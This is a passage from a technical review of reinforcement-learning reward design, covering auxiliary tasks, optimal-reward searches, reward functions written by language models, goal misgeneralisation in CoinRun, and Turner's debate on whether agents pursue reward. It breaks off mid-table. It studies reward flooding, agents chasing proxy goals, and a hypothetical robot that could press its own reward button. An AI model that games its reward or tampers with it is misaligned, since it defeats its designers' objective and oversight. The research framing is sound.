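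When rewards are rare, the main task alone does little to train the network to distinguish one state from another. Until the agent finds a reward, the correct value of every state it knows is zero, and a network can output zero while ignoring its input. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) analyses how features change during temporal-difference learning and uses the results to choose auxiliary tasks for environments with rare rewards. The chosen task, predicting random cumulants, performed strongly on Atari games. A cumulant is any signal whose future sum the agent learns to predict as if it were a reward, and the random ones had no connection to the main task.

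Even random signals can teach a network something about how states follow one another. If c(s) is the signal in state s, and s′ is always the next state, the prediction is

V(s) = c(s) + γV(s′)

The predictions for s and s′ therefore share most of their terms. Suppose the signals are independent with a variance of 1, γ is 0.9 and no state repeats. The squared difference between the predictions for two consecutive states then averages 1.05, compared with 10.5 for two states whose future paths share no states. A network that predicts many such signals has to give similar features to states that soon lead to the same states, and this similarity also helps it predict real rewards.

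This is a reason to expect better features, but it doesn't guarantee them. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the lack of theoretical guarantees as a drawback of auxiliary tasks. *Work in Progress* (2020) suggests that these tasks may help by giving the network more frequent training signals or by making updates less variable. In either case, the auxiliary task would change the speed of learning but not its target.

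### Separate policies that share experience

Auxiliary tasks can also help an agent find a rare reward if their policies take turns controlling it. In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) used this approach to teach robot arms from sparse rewards. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X, unrelated to soft actor-critic), gives each reward its own policy, and a scheduler learns which policy should act next to make progress on the main task.

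Suppose a robot has to grasp a block and put it in a box, and random movements achieve each part once in a hundred attempts. Random movements would complete the whole task about once in ten thousand attempts. If an auxiliary policy has learned to grasp reliably, the robot can run that policy first and then move randomly, which would complete the task about once in a hundred attempts.

Every policy can learn from every step, even if another policy chose the action. After a successful grasp, for example, the program updates the grasping policy with a reward of 1 and the main policy with a reward of 0. Learning this way requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy from the actions of another. It also requires rewards that the program can compute for any step, as *What, not how* (2020) points out.

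The main policy never receives the grasping reward, so nothing in its training encourages it to grasp a block repeatedly, or to grasp at all if pushing works better. If value estimates were stored in a table and the robot had enough varied experience, the auxiliary policies would affect only how quickly the main policy learns. When experience is limited, they can also affect which behaviour it learns, because the robot may practise grasping so much that it rarely tries pushing.

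*Action Guidance* (2020) similarly splits learning between two agents in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. An auxiliary agent learns from shaped rewards, and the main agent learns only from the sparse reward. Early in training, the auxiliary agent often chooses the actions, which gives the main agent experience of useful play. The main agent gradually takes over. It can therefore drop bad habits that the shaped reward encourages, provided it tries something better often enough.

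In one experiment, the main agent learned to play the full game from the match result alone. Its opponent played at random, and the paper leaves stronger opponents to future work. Many styles of play can beat a random opponent, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the main agent can move beyond its guide.

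## Fitting a reward to a limited learner

Most of the methods in the last three sections try to keep an added reward from changing the agent's final behavior, for example by making the reward cancel out, fade away or train a separate policy. But a bounded agent may never reach the best policy, so protecting that policy helps it little. The designer can instead choose whichever training reward makes that agent score highest on the task objective, even if the reward always differs from the objective.

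### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write this choice as an equation. It involves an agent A, a set R of rewards it could learn from, and a distribution P over the environments it might face. When the agent learns from a reward r in an environment M, the result is a history h of everything it observed and did. A function F scores this history by the task objective. The optimal reward is

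r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ A(r) in M

Here argmax picks out the reward with the highest expected score. Finding that reward is the optimal reward problem from the first section, and it involves optimisation at two levels. At the inner level, the agent tries to collect as much of r as it can, without regard to F. At the outer level, the designer compares rewards only by the F they lead to. If R includes the task objective itself, r* has an expected score at least as high as the objective's, because the designer could have chosen the objective. Whether r* scores higher depends on the agent.

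The four-state chain from the section on shaping illustrates this. The agent starts in state 0, and the only reward is 1 for entering state 3, three moves away. Suppose the agent knows the chain perfectly but plans only one step ahead, and chooses at random when two actions tie. In states 0 and 1 both actions score zero, so it moves at random until it reaches state 2, one move from the goal. It takes seven moves on average to reach the goal, instead of three. A small reward for each step to the right removes the ties. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal for γ = 0.9.

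| Steps the agent plans ahead | Goal reward only | Plus 0.1 per step right | Plus 0.5 per step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 3 | never arrives |

Both bonuses are optimal for the agent that plans one step ahead, but with the larger one, an agent that plans three steps ahead falls into the endless loop described in the section on shaping. In state 2, finishing at once is worth 1.5, while stepping back, returning and then finishing is worth 1.67.

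An unlimited agent gains nothing from either bonus. With the task objective as its reward, it already achieves the highest possible score on that objective, so any other reward can at best match that score, as potential-based shaping does. This is the conjecture by Sorg and colleagues from the first section, and it follows almost directly if "unlimited" means that the agent can choose the best possible way of turning its history into actions.

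That definition is demanding because such an agent must also explore as well as possible while it is still learning. Tabular Q-learning can eventually find the best policy, but F measures performance over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning. An agent whose lifetime ends before it finishes learning is therefore also bounded, and a different reward can help it.

### Hungry and thirsty agents

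Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward in a simulated world called Hungry–Thirsty. It is a 6×6 grid divided by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The food and water stay in the same corners throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps, but they may be elsewhere for the next agent.

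The agents used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Each of 3,240 candidate rewards gave one value between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues scored each candidate with the best of several learning and exploration rates. The best reward was:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1.0 |
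| Neither | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst, which the fitness score ignores. A hungry agent loses 0.04 less per step when it isn't thirsty, so a drink improves its reward immediately. If only eating were rewarded, the agent would have to learn the value of drinking from the next meal, by updating its estimates back along the whole path between food and water.

Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so at 0.04 per step it avoids about 0.4 in penalties, which is less than the reward for a single meal. Rewards that made avoiding thirst more attractive kept the agent at the water, where it drank often and ate too little.

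A reward that was positive after eating and zero otherwise did very poorly, and Singh and colleagues suggest this was because it could never be negative. The best fitness-based reward could use a negative value for hunger, and it did much better, for the same reason that a constant shift helped Müller and Kudenko's shaped agents.

The reward and the agent's value estimates hold different knowledge. Water makes eating possible in every environment, so the search could build this into the reward. The water's location changes from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn it and store it in its value estimates.

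A second world shows why such a reward sometimes has to last. It has two boxes that contain food when they are closed, and the agent must open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 in most other situations. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while there was nothing to eat, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started to learn about the boxes only when food appeared.

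A potential-based bonus for opening boxes only acts like a starting estimate, so its effect might not have lasted long enough to help. Singh and colleagues point out that the agent could have stopped opening boxes before the food arrived.

### Different limits need different rewards

Sorg and colleagues tested how the best reward depends on the agent's limitations. In their first experiment, a 3×3 grid has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see the worm and learns a model of the grid, but it plans only d steps ahead, and from some positions it must plan eight steps ahead to find a route to the worm.

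They added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current state:

R(s, a) = β_E × (1 if the agent has just eaten) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. The second bracketed term is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken twenty steps ago. An agent that finds no worm within its range therefore goes somewhere it hasn't been lately instead of moving at random.

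For each d from 0 to 9, they searched for the best β_E and β_c. At d = 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can affect it. At d = 8 or more, the plain objective already led to the best behaviour. In between, the fitted reward helped a great deal, and in some cases an agent using it did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the plain objective. A fitted reward is therefore most useful for an agent that can plan far enough to follow it, but not far enough to find the best behaviour using the plain objective.

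Three further experiments left the planning depth unlimited but gave the agent a faulty picture of its surroundings. In the first, the agent could see the worm only when it stood on the same cell. In the second, it could not distinguish two neighbouring cells in a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, but in the agent's model the worm's location had no effect on how the agent moved. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps. In the last column, the first row is for an agent that remembers where it has already looked, and the other two rows are for the best agent that avoids the troublesome cells.

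| What the agent gets wrong | Random actions | Objective as reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm invisible from a distance | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark cells look the same | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind depends on the worm | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the agent with the plain objective did far worse than one acting at random. It treated what it could see as the full state, so its model kept predicting worms where it had once found them, and it got stuck. The best reward put much more weight on recency (0.989) than on eating (0.147). The worm keeps moving, so the agent must keep searching for its whole life, and a novelty bonus that fades would eventually stop helping.

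In the dark room, the agent with the plain objective repeatedly went in and out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. A reward based on recency would not have fixed this. The best reward penalized places where the agent's model had recently made errors, and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions so that the agent built a model in the first place. With this reward, the agent took the long way round. A similar reward worked for the agent with the fan, whose model was wrong in a different way.

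The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The objective is −1 per step until the arm succeeds. The agents used Q-learning with approximate values, and the best reward was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, where height ranges from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward helped at every level of approximation except the coarsest.

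This reward would be risky for a more skilled agent. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the experiment did not discount later rewards. An agent that learned to keep the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would therefore collect more reward than one that crossed the line. The Q-learning agents evidently did not find such a policy, so the reward served the objective partly because the agents were limited.

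### Searching for a reward

Exhaustive search is practical only in small worlds, because scoring one reward means training agents from scratch, usually several times. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) instead used PushGP, an existing system that evolves computer programs, to evolve programs that compute a reward. The search built each new generation from the programs whose agents ate more in Hungry–Thirsty.

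With hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution could choose any value, not just those on a preset list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the reward slightly more. Niekum also added up to four inputs of random numbers, which slowed the search relatively little. These were early results in one small world, and testing each candidate reward still required its own agents.

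Gradients can use each round of training more efficiently, because they indicate in which direction to change the reward. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply them to a common situation. The designer has the task's own reward r_p and a rough extra reward r_aux, and doesn't know whether the extra one will help. Their method, BARFI, learns how to combine them:

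r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s)r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s)r_aux(s, a)

At the inner level, an ordinary policy-gradient method trains a policy with parameters θ on r_φ. At the outer level, BARFI adjusts φ and the discount γ to maximise J(θ) − λγ, where J is the expected return from r_p alone. The penalty λγ favours rewards that lead to good policies even at a low γ, which is close to what Sowerby and colleagues sought with their subjective discount.

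The hard part is to work out how a small change in φ would alter the policy at the end of training. Once training has settled, the average update Δ(θ, φ) is zero. If φ changes slightly, θ has to move until the update is zero again, and so

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

Multiplying this by dJ/dθ gives the effect of φ on the task.

For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, θ = 1 is best for the task, and a bad extra reward with weight φ favours θ = 3. The agent maximises −(θ − 1)² − φ(θ − 3)². When φ is 1, it settles at θ = 2, and the formula gives dθ/dφ = 0.5. At θ = 2, the task score, −(θ − 1)², falls at a rate of 2 per unit of θ, so it falls at a rate of 1 per unit of φ. BARFI therefore lowers φ, and θ moves back towards 1.

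In one grid, an agent gets 100 points at the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the centre. Adding the two rewards can lead the agent to circle around the centre, as the repeated bonus can in the 3×3 grid. BARFI learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty. Gupta and colleagues also tested helpful and harmful extra rewards in Cart Pole.

| How the rewards were combined | Extra reward for a good policy's actions | Extra reward for a bad policy's actions |
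|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 |
| Simple sum | 499 | 9 |
| Potential-based form | 9 | 500 |

BARFI lost a few points when the advice was good but avoided very poor results when it was bad. The reversed results in the last row fit the earlier point that potentials over actions steer an agent against the advice unless the agent adds Φ(s, a) back.

A learned reward can also compensate for a flaw in the algorithm. Common policy-gradient methods leave out a factor of γᵗ for the decision at step t, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues prove that some combination of reward and discount restores the unbiased update, if the reward function is flexible enough. There is no reason to expect a reward that corrects one algorithm to suit another without the flaw. The method also assumes that the inner training converges, which doesn't happen reliably with some algorithms.

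### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward as a short piece of code from a description of the task. Ma and colleagues made this approach well known with Eureka (2023). Eureka has a language model propose reward functions, trains agents on them in simulation, and improves the most successful functions through evolutionary search, testing hundreds of candidates. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used at most four calls to the language model and investigated why the first attempt fails.

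Their main tests were in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rare rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each reward function, and PPO trained an agent on it for 3,000 episodes. Two kinds of failure were common.

- **Reward flooding.** Small rewards on every step add up to more than the task reward. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward in a task where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
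- **Misread interfaces.** The code confuses the numbers that stand for different actions, or relies on information that the simulator doesn't provide.

Some functions also gave bonuses that were too small to matter, but this was rarer and harder to distinguish from ordinary training problems.

To repair a reward, a program trains an agent on it for 500 episodes and checks for warning signs. An average training reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding, and values below 0.1 for both suggest that the bonuses are too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the measurements and the warning, and rewrites the code, up to three times. The table gives success rates for two tasks, broken down by the parts of this feedback.

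| Added reward | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised from measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking the model to try again with only the measurements helped little. Most of the improvement came with the general list of mistakes, and the further gain from specific warnings was too small to distinguish from chance with ten runs. The model may therefore not need the trial runs at all, only better instructions at the start.

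Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models on the two tasks, giving the first attempt the same list and a complete description of the interface. Revision then changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the full description, the reward functions no longer contained mistakes about the interface. Much of the "diagnosis" can therefore happen before any training, though results varied so widely between runs that revision may still help in some cases.

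The warnings can also make rewards worse. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the check for flooding raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite good rewards. Simulated running and hopping have no success to record, so the success rate was always zero. The program therefore reported flooding in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

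The added rewards didn't help everywhere. In LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without an added reward, 54.4% with the revised rewards, and 38.2% with the first attempts. All the experiments used PPO, so they cannot show whether a repaired reward is good in general or only for PPO.

### Rewards designed by trial and error

Most designers do a version of this search by hand. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward designed this way suits the algorithm and settings the designer was using. Booth and colleagues tested how well such rewards suit other algorithms and settings.

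They returned to Hungry–Thirsty, with episodes of 200 steps, and scored every agent by the number of steps without hunger. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by score. Then they changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 rewards that experts had written. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of rewards that keep their order minus the share that swap. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

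| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN, a variant of DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that about 53% of pairs kept their order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Even between PPO and A2C, which are both actor-critic methods, more than a third of the pairs changed order.

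Some of this disagreement has other causes. With only ten agents per reward, chance variation lowers τ even if the rewards are equally good in both settings. Changing the discount can also change which policy is optimal under a given reward. But large differences remained when the runs were repeated. With rewards of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the four states, in the order of the earlier table, DDQN agents scored 232,055 over their training and A2C agents 107. Another 30 runs of each confirmed that this difference was not due to chance.

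For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task measure itself, which is 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise. This kind of reward did very poorly with Q-learning in the 2009 experiments. The two tests also differ in other ways, such as episode length, but the contrast is what one would expect if the thirst penalty made up for a weakness of simple Q-learning.

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, from four American research universities. Most were graduate students, including 17 doctoral students. Each had one hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry–Thirsty by choosing a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The first 12 used the 6×6 grid, which proved difficult, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid. Each participant received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

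The available algorithms could learn the task from the plain measure, but 97% of participants designed something more elaborate, trying 4.1 different rewards on average. To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with standard settings on every reward the participants had tried. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one of the same participant's discarded rewards beat it by more than 20,000 points with at least one of these algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

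The figure of 15 in 22 is weaker evidence than the rankings. A difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. A typical participant's choice also had about nine chances to lose, since there were about three discarded rewards and three algorithms. Losing to a discarded reward under a standard algorithm doesn't prove that the chosen reward was better under the participant's own algorithm.

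The study also found that only 14 of the 30 final rewards made the right behaviour optimal in every layout. Most participants (83%) had rewarded each state according to how good it was, without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One participant's reward gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the optimal policy was to stay at the water and drink for ever. The best reward from the 2009 search gives this state −0.01, so waiting at the water never earns anything.

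### Checking whether the ranking holds

The optimal reward problem is to find a reward that fits the agent, so a good fit to one algorithm is a fault only when somebody uses the reward for something else, such as comparing algorithms. If a researcher tunes a reward for a complete system and then removes one component, the score may fall only because the reward no longer fits. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a setting of the learner, like its learning rate.

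A designer can test how much a fitted reward depends on the learner by retraining under different conditions. The test should train agents on several candidate rewards and on the plain task objective, then rank the rewards by how well those agents score on the task objective. It helps to repeat the original setting with new random seeds first, because any difference between those two rankings shows how much they vary by chance.

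Next, the designer can change the algorithm and, in a separate test, the discount and learning rate. If the ranking holds about as well as it did with new seeds, the reward probably encodes something useful about the task. If the ranking changes, the reward can still be the right choice for the original agent, but the designer should store it with that agent's settings and repeat the search whenever those settings change.

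A designer can test whether the fitted reward only makes up for a temporary limit by training agents for longer or with a deeper planner. If agents trained on the plain objective catch up with those trained on the fitted reward, the fitted reward was speeding up learning, and the designer can drop it when data are plentiful. If they do better, the fitted reward may be leading agents to a different optimum, as the bonus of 0.5 did in the chain.

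Training for longer can also show that the reward was not the problem. In the hopping task, Wang and colleagues obtained a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes with the standard reward. Their original revision procedure reached 525 after a total of 1,600 episodes. Agents trained on the standard reward for all 1,600 episodes reached 882.

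## Testing what carries over to new situations

The checks at the end of the last section all involve training new agents. Designers also need to know how a finished agent behaves when its surroundings change and it gets no further training. Hessel and colleagues trained their agent again on the control tasks, so their results don't answer this question. A high training return is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after such a change, because the reward affects behaviour only through the situations the agent meets in training. If two goals earn the same return in those situations, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns.

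### Equal returns from different goals

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, which is always at the right end during training. Walking towards the coin and walking right earn the same return. A dense reward for every step closer to the coin would not distinguish the two behaviours, because each of those steps is also a step to the right. If the coin is at the left end during testing, only an agent that walks towards the coin will reach it.

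A very small policy is enough to show what decides between the two. It has two inputs. The input c is 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and the input b never changes. The probability of moving right is

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w_c c + w_b b

Both weights start at zero. A basic policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w_b is always b times w_c as long as the coin stays on the right. The table shows the result if training stops at z = 5.

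| Size of the constant input b | Moves right in training | Moves right when the coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The three agents have the same reward and behave identically in training. The size of a constant input, which has nothing to do with the reward, determines whether they look for the coin. A large neural network has no single number like b, but it also picks up some features more easily than others.

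### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with larger networks in CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent sees the screen, starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level, but in the test levels it was in a random reachable place.

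The agents, trained with PPO, still avoided obstacles in the test levels, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The training levels had varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right end.

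The share of levels in which the agent gets the coin can hide this failure, because the coin is often on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than predicted, so the coin may still have influenced them slightly.

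The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. With 2% of levels altered, an agent that always runs right misses the coin in only some of those levels, so it loses at most 2% of its return, but that loss was enough to favour looking for the coin. The reward and the learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, so this result isolates the effect of varied training data and doesn't compare rewards.

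*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variation in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and these agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around the corner, agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore has to be tested for each task.

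In another maze from these experiments, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to get there. This is a failure if the designer wanted lines, but the reward was equally consistent with colour and shape, and nothing else in training indicated which mattered.

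### Telling a wrong goal from a wrong reward

A reward that is wrong in training can produce the same behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the designer of CoinRun had mistakenly rewarded the agent for touching the end wall. Training would look the same, and in the test levels the agent would again run past the coin. It would collect its full training reward at the wall, whereas an agent trained to get the coin receives nothing there. Scoring the agent in the new situation on both the training reward and the task objective helps distinguish a wrong reward from goal misgeneralisation.

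| Fault | Training reward in the new situation | Task score there | Behaviour there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training reward | high | low | skilled |
| Goal misgeneralisation | low | low | skilled |
| Lost skills | low | low | unskilled |

Marklund and colleagues studied rewards given for a means as if it were an end, which belong in the first row. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent can learn to pursue a means as an end even when it is rewarded only for the end. Their agent collected keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the scarce item. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the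 keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are simpler or more frequent than the intended goal, so leaving out intermediate rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue intermediate steps for their own sake.

Separating the last two rows of the table requires some measure of skill. Langosco and colleagues propose one that compares two explanations of an observed sequence of states and actions τ. Either the agent was pursuing some goal R, or it was following a fixed rule d regardless of any goal:

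p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ|R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ|d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule in advance. Low test reward counts as goal misgeneralisation if p_agent is the larger of the two sums on average. Both sums were calculated in a small grid where the possible goals were the open cells. The probability that behaviour was goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. In larger environments, the sums are too big to calculate and it is hard to choose sensible weights. A designer can instead record simpler signs of skill, such as how often the agent dies or gets stuck.

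An agent's value estimates are not a reliable substitute for testing its behaviour. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were high for images from the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall where the coin usually stood, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The actor and the critic had generalised differently from the same rewards, so the critic's high values near the wall did not show that the agent's goal was to reach it.

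### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

These results bear on a dispute about what trained agents pursue. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent on a reward need not make it seek reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce agents whose main goal is reward.

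His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations, so training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and make the robot carry it to the bin. Later, the robot may learn that the button causes these changes. But if it has never pressed the button itself, or acted to get it pressed, no reward has strengthened a tendency to do so.

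Turner disputes the objection that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects agents for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else.

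Another objection is that, according to convergence theorems like the one for Q-learning, an agent will eventually learn the best policy, which would include pressing the button if that gives the most reward. Turner answers that a real agent wouldn't keep trying every action, as these theorems generally require, because some actions would destroy it.

Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he withdrew this claim in November 2022, saying it was not true in general. The corridor agent is one exception, because its weights start at zero and the coin therefore has no influence on its first move, yet a reward for that move still strengthens the connection between the coin and moving right. Turner's revised claim is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

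The scope of Turner's argument is also disputed. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, the writer gwern maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearest for planners such as those of Sorg and colleagues. If such an agent's model includes the button, the agent can identify pressing it as the best plan without ever having tried it. In 2023, Turner added a note that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, although he writes elsewhere in the essay that he expects the main lessons to apply more widely.

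In a review posted below Turner's essay, one reader agrees that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, but has some sympathy for those who think the essay goes too far and that reward-seeking is a hypothesis worth taking seriously. Turner himself expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary goal.

CoinRun supports the weaker of Turner's claims, that an agent trained on a reward can end up pursuing something else. It can't show whether agents would choose reward over the task, because collecting the coin both earned the reward and completed the task. Testing that would require offering a capable agent a choice between the reward and the task.

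### Whether dense rewards harm transfer

A dense reward might make an agent less adaptable by leading it along one route. Suppose breadcrumbs in the 3×3 grid lead down the left edge and along the bottom to the goal. An agent that always follows them visits five of the nine cells. If an obstacle then blocks the bottom left corner, the agent has to go through cells it has never visited. An agent that has tried all six shortest paths has visited every cell and is more likely to have learned another route.

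In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) planned to test this idea with children and artificial agents in the same three-dimensional mazes. Children aged four to six used a controller with the same four movements an agent would have. In one group, a trail of apples led to the goal in the first phase. In the second phase, the apples were gone and the child had to find the goal again in the same place. In the third, the main route to the goal was blocked. Each child then repeated all three phases in a new maze.

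Kosoy and colleagues expected children and agents that had followed a dense reward to find the goal faster in the second phase but more slowly in the third, when the route was blocked. They thought some agents might never find it after that. Their preliminary results for the children confirmed only part of this. The children with apples explored less but did no worse when the route was blocked. The experiment has no results for agents, so their predicted failure remains a hypothesis.

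Even a clear difference between the groups would have been hard to attribute to reward density. According to the detailed description of the experiment, the maze without apples also had no goal in the first phase, so the groups differed both in how much guidance they received and in whether they had seen the goal before they had to look for it.

In a related experiment, Kosoy and colleagues measured how much of a maze children explored when nobody gave them a goal. Children who explored about 22% of the maze later took 95 steps on average to find a goal in it, and those who explored up to 71% took 66 steps. But early exploration did not correlate with the number of steps children took once the direct route was blocked. The children chose how much to explore, so other differences between them could explain the faster searches.

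### Starting sparse and adding guidance later

If guidance early in training limits exploration, a designer could add it later. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a sparse reward first, then added shaping based on the distance to the goal. The shaping potential was the greatest possible distance minus the agent's current distance. They compared this order with its reverse, trying three switching times for each, and with using either reward throughout.

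Wiewiora's equivalence implies that, for a tabular Q-learning agent, turning on the potential Φ has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) once to every value learned so far. The agent therefore gets the same guidance as it would from shaping at the start, but after it has already explored and learned from the sparse reward. Agents with neural networks, like those in these experiments, may not behave exactly this way.

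The table shows average performance, where higher is better. LunarLander is a simulated landing. In the two Reacher tasks, a pole or robot arm must reach a target. The last three rows are Minecraft mazes that the agent sees in first person.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense: early, middle and late switch | Dense to sparse, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7, 63.4, 168.9 | 142.4 |
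| CartPole-Reacher | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2, 14.6, 5.3 | 1.6 |
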